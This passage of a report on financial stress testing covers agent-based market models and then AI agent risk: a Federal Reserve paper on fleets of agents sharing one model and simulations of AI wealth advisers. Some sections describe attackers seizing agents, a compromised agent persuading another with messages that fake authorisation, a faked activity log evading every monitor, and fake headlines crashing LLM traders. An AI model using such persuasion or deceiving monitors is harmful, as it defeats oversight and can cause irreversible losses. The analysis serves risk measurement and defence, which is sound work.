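| Spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, may cluster more at certain sizes | Nasdaq found that quoted prices clustered |

*Validation* (Darley and Outkin, 2007) compared the predictions with the results, and *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019) counted five of the six as correct. The incorrect one appears to be the prediction about trading volume, which is not in Outkin's earlier list of confirmed predictions. It was the only numerical prediction, and its range was very wide.

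The score of five out of six is generous, because a prediction that an effect "may be ambiguous" is hard to disprove, and market makers had already changed their strategies abruptly when the tick was cut in 1997. The evidence on price quality is mixed. The number of shares displayed at Nasdaq's best prices fell by 68% around the switch, but the typical hourly price change fell from 0.97% to 0.75% over the following years.

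The prediction about parasitic strategies was the most impressive, because it was specific and GAO's interviews independently support it. But large investors adapted by splitting their orders into smaller pieces and using electronic trading systems, and their costs for trading Nasdaq stocks fell by 44–50%, according to data from three firms that measure such costs. GAO cautioned that other changes, including the end of the technology bubble, had probably contributed to the fall. Someone who knew only that stepping ahead would become easier might have expected large investors to do worse.

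The simulation also predicted that market makers would be profitable after the change. But firms' revenue from making markets in Nasdaq and similar stocks fell from $9 billion in 2000 to $2.5 billion in 2004, and the number of Nasdaq market makers fell from almost 500 to about 260. According to GAO, falling share prices and competition from new trading systems also contributed to these declines.

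### Forecasting an economy

A harder test is to make many numerical forecasts and compare their errors with those of other methods. Poledna, Miess and colleagues did this in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), using a model of Austria with about 8.9 million simulated people and firms in 62 industries. Households work and shop, firms produce and invest, and buyers search for sellers. Most of the model's numbers, such as tax rates and what each industry buys from the others, come from official statistics.

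Poledna and colleagues started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and averaged 500 runs from each. They compared its forecasts with those of four standard methods. The simplest predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's. A vector autoregression does something similar with several linked statistics at once, and a vector error correction model also allows for long-run relationships between them. The fourth is a DSGE model, a type central banks often use. Such models usually represent all households as a single one that plans rationally for the future.

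| Typical error in forecasts of GDP | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest method | 0.52% | 1.26% | 2.89% |
| Vector autoregression | 0.45% | 1.78% | 5.83% |
| Vector error correction model | 0.40% | 0.77% | 2.06% |
| DSGE model | 0.51% | 1.36% | 2.78% |
| Agent-based model | 0.51% | 1.33% | 2.97% |

The vector error correction model had the smallest errors. The agent-based model was about as accurate as the DSGE model and the simplest method. Its error when forecasting three years ahead was about half that of the vector autoregression, but even this difference was not statistically significant. Ten years contain only about three separate three-year periods, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

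The model may resemble the simplest method partly because its people and firms use the same kind of rule to predict growth. Poledna and colleagues also used revised statistics, some of which appear four or five years late, so nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time.

The model's accuracy varied more across individual industries. It forecast construction significantly better than a vector autoregression did, but its three-year error for real estate was almost four times the autoregression's. One reason is that official statistics include an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, which the model does not represent well. A stress test that trusted the model because of its accurate GDP forecasts could still be badly wrong about property.

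Stress testers mostly need conditional forecasts, which start from an assumed shock. When Poledna and colleagues gave the models the actual path of trade and, where possible, government spending, all of them forecast GDP three years ahead more accurately. The typical error was about 1.3% for the agent-based model, 1.4% for the simplest method, 1.1% for the vector error correction model and 1.0% for the DSGE model. But the DSGE model's errors for household spending were about three times those of the simplest method, largely because of how the researchers had to fit it to the trade data.

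In April 2020 some of the researchers published a forecast of the first COVID-19 lockdown's effects. They gave the model job losses by industry and an outside forecast of trade, and it predicted that Austria's economy would shrink by slightly more than 6% that year. It shrank by 6.6%. This is better evidence than a forecast of past events, but it is only one case. Austria locked down again in November, which the scenario did not include, so errors may have cancelled out.

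A later model, in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), added housing markets and more realistic differences between households. Across 38 countries, it forecast significantly better than both Poledna and colleagues' model and the simplest method. Agent-based models can therefore compete with standard ones at forecasting ordinary ups and downs, but this does not show that they can predict a crash.

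### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Researchers have since reproduced this "flash crash" in simulations. In one that Choi and Choi describe, Gao and colleagues calibrated a simulated market to futures trades timed to the millisecond, then added a single large selling program. They found that the severity of the crash depended mainly on buyers disappearing, not on the size of the order alone. The severity could change sharply with how many contracts market makers were willing to hold and how quickly value investors reacted.

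This shows that a large order and buyers pulling out are enough to cause such a crash. But Gao and colleagues already knew which order to add and what the result should look like, so we can't conclude that the model would have predicted the crash.

In their account of flash crashes, Choi and Choi describe no forecast made beforehand. The Nasdaq simulation had some of the ingredients of a flash crash, including traders who profited from stepping ahead of others without supplying much liquidity. But it covered only one stock, and a sudden crash was not among its six main predictions.

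Models of electronic order books became prominent in the 2000s, so someone could probably have tried adding a huge sell order to one before 2010. The data may also have contained warning signs. Researchers later documented thousands of tiny crashes in American shares between 2006 and 2011, which were too fast to show up in daily prices.

Researchers who simulated markets after the crash agree more about how it happened than about what to do. Kårvik and colleagues found that adding high-frequency traders, who use computers to trade extremely quickly, made flash crashes more common. Leal and Napoletano found that the same traders were among the first to return after a crash. Restricting them might therefore make crashes rarer but recoveries slower.

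### Different rules, same patterns

Modellers often check agent-based models against patterns in market data. One pattern is fat tails, where extreme price moves are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Another is clustered volatility, where large moves tend to follow large moves and small moves tend to follow small ones. The main objection to agent-based models is that many different rules produce these patterns, so matching them is weak evidence that a model's rules are right.

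Some models produce fat tails through herding, but the Nasdaq simulation produced them without any herding rule, even though the stock's true value followed a bell curve. If a regulator took fat tails as proof of herding and discouraged traders from copying one another, the policy might have no effect.

In the 1990s researchers noticed that Nasdaq spreads clustered at certain sizes. This led to accusations of collusion among dealers, an official investigation and a settlement. In the simulation, spreads clustered without any collusion. The dealers may still have colluded, but the pattern alone was not enough to show it.

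The patterns are also less universal than modellers once thought. Ratliff-Crain tested 11 supposedly standard patterns on short-term returns of 30 large American stocks over 101 days in 2018 and 2019. The data supported eight of the patterns but not the other three.

Economists have a related worry about what Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality". People can be less than perfectly rational in endless ways, and a modeller with enough adjustable numbers can make almost any set of rules fit the past. Even correct rules may stop working after a policy change, because people adapt to the new policy. This is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas. Outkin notes, for example, that traders may speed up, leave or start exploiting price differences between exchanges.

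### What data and comparisons can fix

Modellers can narrow the choice of rules by calibrating them on individual behaviour, as the Nasdaq team did, but this can take a lot of data. In *Systemic Risk in Finance*, Hałaj describes a model of Canada's banks that follows a sudden withdrawal of deposits through loans between banks, shared assets and market sentiment. It uses monthly reports from each bank on its sources of funding, the due dates and currencies of its debts, and the assets it has already pledged as collateral. These reports are much more useful for measuring loans between banks and shared assets than for measuring how fear spreads.

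Such data cannot show how people will behave under a rule that does not exist yet. The Nasdaq team could not use records from when ticks were 6.25 cents to predict what market makers would do with one-cent ticks. Letting the simulated traders learn partly solves this problem, because they can find strategies that nobody has used. Choi and Choi also cite a study in which learning actors in a large economic model settled on fairly simple rules, which offers some support for writing simple rules from the start.

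Many modellers reply that they want to compare policies, not predict exact prices. An error cancels out of the comparison when the policy doesn't affect the source of the error. For example, a simulation might make trading 20% too volatile both before and after a change. But the Nasdaq team's forecast of trading volume compared large and small ticks, and it was still far too high.

With AI agents, a tester can run the agent itself in the simulation, instead of guessing a rule for its behavior, and see how it reacts to a proposed policy. Later experiments with language models use the models themselves as agents in this way.

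## A Federal Reserve model of a fleet of agents built on one model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two Federal Reserve researchers (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), tries to work out how risks add up when thousands of agents depend on the same foundation model. Simulating one company's agents does not show this, so the paper adapts the formulas that banks use for loans. It calls a group of agents built on one model a fleet. The August 2026 paper is preliminary and gives the researchers' own views, not the Fed's. They chose its numbers for illustration, so the results show how a fleet could fail but not how likely any real one is to do so.

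### From bad loans to harmful actions

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers. If a borrower owes £1 million, has a 2% chance of default and would cost the bank 40% of the money by defaulting, the expected loss is £8,000. Nagaraj and Lee replace each number with an equivalent for agents:

| For a loan | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action |
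| Share of the money lost in a default | Severity of the harm, after any repairs |
| Amount owed at default | Reach: how many accounts, records or systems the action can affect |

The probability of a harmful action depends on how long the agent works before a person checks it. If each step has a chance *h* of going wrong, the chance that at least one of *T* steps does is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at 0.4%, this is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, although they describe the increase as more than proportional.

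Reach includes permissions that the agent rarely uses, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can use every permission it has. Banks similarly count part of their unused credit lines as exposure, because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on them.

An attack can make all three numbers worse at once. In the paper's simulation of customer-service agents, an attack raises the chance of harm at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the share of harm that people can repair from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the agent's reach by 2.5. Over 12 steps, the formula then gives an expected harm about 240 times as high as without the attack.

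Multiplying the averages of the three numbers leaves this out. In 500,000 simulated sessions, this method gave an average financial loss of $838, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3% of all sessions and in 98% of the 1% with the largest losses.

### What takes the place of capital

A bank holds capital to absorb losses larger than it expects. Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent for agents, partly because the harms have no common unit. In a single session an agent might lose money, leak customer records and break a regulation, and there is no agreed way to measure these harms on one scale. The protections are not interchangeable either, since hiring more reviewers does not make a deleted database easier to restore. Some harm is also permanent, since no reserve can make leaked records secret again the way a bank's capital can replace lost money.

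They would have a company work out which combinations of controls keep every type of harm within its own limit. This would replace setting an amount of capital. The controls include human review, ways to reverse an action, narrower permissions and switches that stop an agent.

The argument is convincing for leaked records but less so for money. Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that nobody can recover as irreversible harm. But to the bank that made it, the payment is a loss in pounds that capital can absorb, much like a defaulted loan. A stress test could still compare an agent's financial losses with its owner's capital, and use separate limits for other harms.

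### Losses that more agents cannot average away

If agents' losses are unrelated, a bad day for one tends to coincide with an ordinary day for the others, so the average loss across a large fleet is predictable. Shared faults weaken this protection. Suppose each of *N* agents has a loss with variance σ², and any two losses have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is *N*σ² plus *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ², one term for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average loss:

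σ²[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ]

As the fleet grows, this falls towards ρσ² and no further. The table shows the typical variation in the average loss (its standard deviation) as a percentage of the variation for one agent:

| Number of agents | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 68% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 32% | 63% |

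However large the fleet, its average loss varies at least as much as that of 1/ρ independent agents. At a correlation ρ of 0.4, using a thousand agents reduces this variation no more than using two or three independent ones.

Nagaraj and Lee apply this formula to systems that monitor agents. If five monitors all read the same activity log, an attacker who fakes the log evades all five. They measure the fleet's own losses with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. This suits a stress test better than variance, which also counts harmless variation.

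In their version, each agent has losses of its own that average μ, and with probability *p* a shared fault costs every agent a further *M*. If *s* is the share of cases that count as the worst, and *p* is no larger than *s*, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet is:

μ + *Mp*/*s*

In the paper's example, μ is 0.15, *M* is 1, *p* is 3% and *s* is 5%. The shared fault is present in three fifths of the worst cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, compared with an average loss of 0.18. The expected shortfall was still 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents.

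The same numbers can show how much a company would gain by dividing its fleet equally among several models. Suppose each model has its own 3% chance of a fault, and the faults are independent:

| Number of models | Average loss | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Adding a second model helps only a little, because a fault in at least one of two models is almost twice as likely as a fault in a single model, though each fault affects only half the fleet. Using ten models helps a lot, but only if their faults are independent.

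### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have tested this independence by comparing models' errors on the same questions, which gives indirect evidence about ρ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

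Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this, using 38 models and ten sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap in wrong answers than chance and 1 means complete overlap, the average pair of models scored about 0.14.

They also measured how similar the models were by compressing their replies to unrelated prompts together and checking how much the text shrank. The overlap in errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. A company could use such a test to choose models that are less likely to fail together. For a stress test, though, the adjustment leaves out part of the danger, because a mistake that every model tends to make is a common exposure.

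Other researchers have calculated correlations, which are closer to the ρ in the formula. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared errors across 62 tasks, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions.

| Test | Models compared | Average correlation of errors |
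|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| Judging answers | Different versions of Google's Gemini | 0.40 |
| Judging answers | A leading model and a model with downloadable weights | 0.07 |
| 62 tasks | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |
| 62 tasks | Eight other leading models | 0.90 |
| Forecasting | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |

If losses were as correlated as these errors, an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to only about 14 independent ones at the lowest figure and barely more than one at the highest. Much of the difference between the figures comes from the tasks. Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.12 on the 62 tasks but 0.74 in forecasting. A surprising event makes everybody's forecast wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation, although the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically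 only 0.1–0.3. A tester would therefore have to measure ρ for a pair of models on the work that the agents actually do, rather than look up a single value.

An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on about 3% of questions, far more than a standard credit-risk model predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models. To reproduce the 3%, the researchers had to raise the correlation to 0.88 on one set of questions and 0.64 on a harder one. Banks that rely on average correlations can likewise underestimate how many loans will default together.

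Asking several models to vote may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because the models shared errors and partly because weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

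All this evidence concerns only answers, and agents can differ in other ways. Tieman and Markou did not test models with tools or memory, either of which could make two agents' errors more or less alike. A later simulation of AI wealth advisers suggests that using several providers may not stop the advisers from selling at the same time.

### When a fault spreads from agent to agent

A fault can also start with one agent and keep spreading as others copy it, if each faulty agent passes it to more than one other on average. If a faulty output reaches an average of five other agents and each has a 0.3 probability of accepting it, each fault causes 1.5 more on average. A check that halves the probability of acceptance cuts this to 0.75, and the fault dies out after reaching an average of about four agents, including the first.

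Even above the threshold of one, a fault cannot keep growing forever, because it increasingly reaches agents that already have it. If each fault causes *R* more at first, and the links between agents are random, a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the fleet, where:

*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*)

| Chance that an agent accepts the fault | New faults per fault | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
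| 0.15 | 0.75 | No large outbreak |
| 0.24 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 80% |

*S* is also the chance that a single fault starts a large outbreak. When each fault causes an average of 1.5 new ones, 42% of single faults die out by chance, so a dangerous fleet could still survive two in a row about one time in six.

Dividing a fleet into isolated groups limits the damage. If each fault causes two new ones, an outbreak that starts in one of four equal groups can reach only 20% of the fleet, rather than 80%. But an attacker who gets into all four groups could still reach 80%, and a bad update to the shared model would cause faults in every group at once.

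Links between real agents are unlikely to be random. If a few agents send results to many others, a fault can spread at a lower average acceptance rate than the table suggests. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on the network, so a tester would need a map of which agents use which others' results, as well as the acceptance rate.

### Deference and persuasion

Agents may also react to what other agents are doing. Nagaraj and Lee model this deference by adding a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to each agent's own harm. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so when λ is 0.5, the expected shortfall in their example doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. If λ never changes and the agents share no faults, deference raises the average harm without making it less predictable.

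The result is different if agents defer to one another more under stress. Suppose the agents share no model, prompt or tool, and λ is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 in the most stressful 3% of cases. Average harm is 0.17 in normal cases and 0.38 under stress. The expected shortfall is 0.29, well above the overall average of 0.17. The agents' common exposure comes from how they respond to one another, so using a wider range of models would not remove it.

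Splitting the agents into 16 separate groups would remove about four fifths of this extra risk, but only if each group faced its own stresses. A market-wide crisis would affect them all. Nagaraj and Lee also say that the idea that agents become more deferential under stress is a conjecture no experiment has yet tested. They suggest repeating existing herding experiments with less time or with conflicting information.

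Faults can also spread through persuasion. An attacker who controls one agent may be unable to break into a second, but can have the first send the second a message that makes a harmful request look authorised. The second agent then carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions. Separating the agents' passwords and networks does not prevent this if they can still send each other messages.

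The main version of the paper's model adds the two routes together. If each fault causes 0.8 new ones through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. A company that tested only the technical links would wrongly conclude that faults die out.

This example assumes that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the misleading message, the larger of the two numbers determines whether a fault spreads. Here that number is 0.8, so the fault dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think their assumption usually holds when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something into a file that other agents read. Where it does not hold, adding the two numbers overestimates the risk.

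To make persuasion harder, companies can limit which agents may message each other, label instructions with their source, and ensure that an agent's request never carries the authority of the agent's owner.

### Can monitoring replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that no amount of monitoring can make up for a lack of prevention when harm is irreversible. They use "prevention" to mean making an action impossible, for example by taking away an agent's permission to delete a database.

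In the example, irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 occur in about 0.6% of sessions under the worst conditions considered. These transfers alone bring the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to at least about $30,000. The simulated average is $148,000 because many transfers are much larger than $50,000. The company's limit is $2,500, so the system fails however much the company spends on review and repair.

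The result that more review does not help is unsurprising because it depends on the assumption that review never stops an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that companies would have to justify the assumption for each system. In another of the paper's simulations, reviewers do stop 90% of the harmful actions they check.

If review can intercept these transfers, it would have to stop more than 98% of them to cut the $148,000 to below $2,500. Stopping 90% would still leave $14,800, which is too much.

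Two reviewers who each stop 90% would together stop 99% if their mistakes were independent, leaving a loss of about $1,500. But if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.42, as they did for the leading models that judged answers, they would stop only about 95% and leave a loss of about $7,100. So monitoring can be enough in principle, but two AI reviewers may give much less protection than you would expect from their individual scores.

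A later chapter reaches the same conclusion as the original claim by assuming instead that the harmful action takes no time. A monitor that reacts to the action is then too late, however fast it is. But many actions take time to become final. If a payment can be cancelled for ten minutes, a monitor that needs two minutes to notice and cancel it can stop it in time.

Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because it is part of the system's design, which makes the claim partly a matter of definition. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the payment, so prevention and monitoring depend on each other here.

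The advice is still sound for actions that really are instant. A trading firm can set a maximum order size that its agent cannot exceed, which is safer than looking for oversized orders after they have gone through. However, the agent then cannot place an order above that limit even when its owner wants one.

### What a tester could measure

The paper makes no forecast that later events could test, and Nagaraj and Lee leave open how to estimate its numbers. The probability of a shared fault is especially hard to estimate because a company may have seen only one such fault or none. A stress test can avoid this problem by assuming the fault has happened, but the tester would still need to know how the agents respond to one another.

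A shared fault, a fault that spreads and growing deference can all make many agents fail together, so records of total losses would not be enough to tell these causes apart. They call for different remedies, since a wider range of models would help against a shared fault but might do nothing about deference. Nagaraj and Lee suggest distinguishing them with experiments that change which agents can communicate or how strongly they respond to one another. If agents still fail together after a tester cuts off their messages, for example, a shared fault becomes a more likely explanation.

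## A simulation of AI wealth advisers selling together

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, harm adds up across agents, but in a market one agent's purchase can cancel another's sale, so agents that think alike may or may not push prices down together. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses fire-sale modelling to test whether they do. It simulates AI agents that manage private investors' savings and measures how much their trades deepen a fall in share prices.

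### The daily loop

The simulation follows 3,000 clients who invest in 20 large American companies. Each trading day, every client's AI adviser goes through four steps:

1. View. The adviser forms an opinion on which shares will do well.
2. Allocation. It tilts the client's portfolio towards those shares. It updates the tilt when the client talks to it, which happens more often when prices are moving sharply.
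3. Risk check. It applies the client's risk rules. Half of the clients have a volatility target, so they hold fewer shares when prices swing more. Three in ten have a loss limit, which halves their shareholdings after a 15% loss.
4. Trade. It places the orders at once, ignoring very small adjustments.

The advisers follow fixed rules, and no language model takes part. After they trade, the net buying or selling of each share moves its price:

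price change = *Y* × σ × √*F*

*F* is the net amount bought or sold, measured in days of normal trading volume, with past trades counting 5% less each day. σ is the size of a typical daily price move, and *Y* is a constant, set to 1. If the typical move is 2%, selling a quarter of a day's volume lowers the price by 1%, and selling a full day's volume lowers it by 2%. Selling four times as much only doubles the fall, whereas the straight-line rule in the earlier example of ten banks would quadruple it. σ rises in a crisis, so the same sale then lowers the price more.

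Kohli builds the market's history from random 20-day stretches of the companies' actual returns between 1990 and 2022. Each AI provider's share of clients comes from figures on chatbot usage in September 2026, when the leader had 80.5%. Chatbot usage may be a poor guide to each provider's share of wealth advice, so Kohli also uses businesses' spending on AI models, where the leader has 40%. Nobody knows how much of the market AI advisers will manage, so Kohli tries shares from 1% to 15%, with 5% as the baseline.

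### Millions of clients, two independent advisers

Each view has a part common to all providers, a part specific to one provider and a part specific to the client. The average correlation between two clients' views is:

(1 − *h*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*]

- *h* is the share of a view's variance that is specific to the client. The baseline is 0.4.
- ρ is the correlation between two providers' views before they tailor them to clients. The baseline is 0.48.
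- *H* is the chance that two randomly chosen clients have the same provider, which is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares. Today's chatbot usage gives 0.66.

The correlation is 0.6 between two clients of the same provider and 0.29 between two clients of different providers. The average over all pairs of clients is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49. By the same reasoning as in the Federal Reserve model, a very large number of clients is then equivalent to 1/0.49, or about 2.0, independent investors.

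| Providers | *H* | Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Today's chatbot shares | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Ten of equal size | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| An unlimited number | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The result is very sensitive to *h*, and Kohli's list of calibration sources includes none for it. With today's providers, raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the number of independent investors from 1.5 to 12.

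The value of ρ comes from an experiment by Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They asked seven language models how they would trade one asset in 64 scenarios, then removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over many models could not reduce it below 0.010, roughly half. This ratio probably overstates how much two advisers would agree, because Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the randomness in single answers. The experiment also had only one asset, so it could not measure agreement about which of 20 shares is best.

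### Shared views and shared risk rules

Kohli's main measure is how far the advisers' own trades push down the share index over five days, taken at the level exceeded only 1% of the time. This report calls it tail selling.

| Share of the market that AI advisers manage | Tail selling |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% |
| 15% | 2.16% |

Tail selling grows roughly with the square root of adoption, which mostly follows from the price-impact rule. The levels are less certain, because another set of baseline runs gave 1.95% instead of 1.41%.

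Kohli also compared the AI advisers with an older kind of automated adviser that has the same views and risk rules but reviews each client once a month, on staggered days. Tail selling was 1.47–1.90 times as large with the AI advisers. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, but the margin of error was 0.79 because Kohli ran only three simulated histories.

Surprisingly, tail selling did not rise when more clients shared a provider. Suppose every adviser comes to prefer share B to share A. They all sell A and buy B, so A falls and B rises. Closer agreement among the advisers widens the gap between the two prices but hardly moves their average. But if the market becomes more volatile, every adviser with a volatility target sells both shares, whichever it prefers, and the whole market falls.

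Under the square-root rule, shared views can reduce the fall in prices. Suppose net sales of 100 shares lower a price by 10p. After advisers have sold 100 shares of A and bought 100 of B, A is down 10p and B is up 10p. Their risk rules then make them sell 20 of each. Net sales of A rise to 120 and net purchases of B shrink to 80, so each price falls by only about 1p more. Without the earlier switch from A to B, selling 20 of each would have lowered both prices by 4.5p. When Kohli replaced the square-root rule with a straight-line one, this benefit largely disappeared, but sharing a provider still did not make tail selling worse.

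All of this assumes that advice is mainly about which shares to own. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied real trading records from an American wealth platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted it shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual shares to index funds, which made their portfolios better diversified. But when investors become pessimistic and sell an index fund, they sell a little of every company in it, so shared views could move the whole market more than they do in Kohli's simulation.

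### What reduces the selling

Kohli tested changes to the advisers' views and to their automatic trading, using the same simulated histories with and without each change:

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| More personal advice (*h* of 0.8) | +6% |
| Large random variations added to each view | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the advisers' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
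| Risk rules that vary between clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The cap is a milder version of the market-wide trading limits that Breeden suggested exploring. It took effect on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when used in the package, because the other two changes had already reduced the bursts of selling. The package raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by an average of about 0.36 percentage points a year, although Kohli could not distinguish the effect from zero in smaller sets of runs under other assumptions.

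In the full simulation, slower trading helped more against loss limits than against volatility targets, although a simplified formula had suggested it would help only against volatility targets. When every client had a volatility target, slower trading cut tail selling by only 19%, while varying the targets cut it by 65%. Slower trading cut tail selling by 34% when every client had a loss limit, and varying the limits had no clear effect. Volatility targets respond to swings that everyone sees and that slower trading cannot prevent. Loss limits cause large sales, which do less damage if buyers have time to return.

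Varying the risk rules unsurprisingly reduces this kind of selling, since Kohli assumed that half the clients had volatility targets and used the same estimate of volatility. The size of the reduction is more informative, and so is the finding that using a mix of providers does not reduce such selling at all.

### Is a variety of providers still worth having?

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that reducing system-wide risk requires limiting dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. European Central Bank research from November 2026 similarly found that shared AI providers could expose financial firms to the same risks even when the firms use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

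Much of this is compatible with Kohli's results because it concerns different losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that a weakness in widely used models could make many firms misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. One bank's bad loan does not cancel another's, so these losses add up in the way Nagaraj and Lee assume. They could also build up over years, and a measure of five-day falls in share prices would not detect them.

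Shared views do disrupt the prices of individual shares. When the advisers acted more strongly on their views, the largest price moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, while tail selling hardly changed. Kohli recommends using a variety of models to reduce this crowding, but the benefit in the simulation was small. Ten equal providers reduced the swings between shares by at most 5%, whereas more personal advice reduced them by up to 15%.

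*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Kohli. In its theoretical model, herding by algorithms is one of three channels of amplification. The total amplification is 1/(1 − *x*), where *x* is proportional to the product of the channels' strengths. If *x* is 0.4, doubling the strength of herding raises the amplification from 1.7 to 5. Reducing similarity would therefore help as much as weakening another channel by the same proportion. In Kohli's simulation, reducing similarity does not help, because the advisers' purchases of some shares offset their sales of others.

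#### When a provider is wrong about the whole market

Kohli also made advisers too pessimistic about future returns for five days, as might happen if an attacker tampered with a provider's data:

| Advisers affected | Share of clients | Largest fall caused in the index |
|---|---|---|
| All providers | 100% | 1.2–1.3% |
| The largest provider by chatbot usage | 80% | 1.05% |
| The largest provider by company spending | 40% | 0.67% |
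| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |

Here the advisers' views move the whole market, and concentration matters a great deal. But splitting the market equally among ten providers would make failures smaller and more frequent without reducing the average damage, as in the earlier example of a fleet divided among several models. If every provider had the same chance of failing, the ten possible falls would add up to 1.9%, compared with 1.05% for today's dominant provider plus smaller amounts for its four rivals. The case for diversification is stronger if failures come from attacks, because a model with many users is a more attractive target, as Nagaraj and Lee argue.

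Diversification protects much less against false information that reaches every provider. When Ross and colleagues gave all the AI traders in a simulated market the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how three language models traded after a fake headline and used the results to drive a simulated market. With 200 agents, the headline caused a crash in 93% of runs when all of them behaved like a DeepSeek model, and in 92% when they were a mix of all three models. *Machine Spirits* (2026) simulated a market with six different models and found that errors common to all the agents still made up 41% of the average squared error.

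#### Who decides to sell?

Wang and Saxena's results also challenge Kohli's assumption that risk rules work the same way whatever the provider. Their DeepSeek model usually sold a losing position after a sharp price fall, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna never traded on price changes alone. In a crash that the agents did not start, the price fell by 9.2% without any agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 12.8% with 400 agents of mixed types. Using a variety of models can therefore reduce market-wide selling if the models themselves decide when to cut risk.

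Which result applies to a real adviser depends on how its owner built it. Wang and Saxena checked the code of seven published trading agents and found no loss or position limit that worked independently of the language model. These were research prototypes, though, and a wealth manager might well use fixed rules like those in Kohli's simulation. A regulator could ask wealth managers which design they use.

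Fixed rules can be worse than the model's own judgement if they force agents to sell. When Wang and Saxena added an automatic order to sell after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led the price to fall by more than half. A limit that made agents stop trading, rather than sell, kept them from deepening the outside crash. Having agents act at different intervals also helped, but only when there were few enough of them. The fake headline still crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents and in 97% with 600.

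### An index tested on simulated economies

A regulator who watched only volatility would hardly notice Kohli's advisers. In a ten-year simulation, the index's annual volatility was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Kohli therefore proposes a fragility index, which a regulator could calculate from total trades and public prices without seeing individual accounts:

fragility = *Y* × σ × √*s* / (1 − *g*)

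*Y* and σ are defined as before, but for the whole market. *s* is the typical daily variation in the advisers' net trading, relative to market volume, and *g* is the estimated feedback gain.
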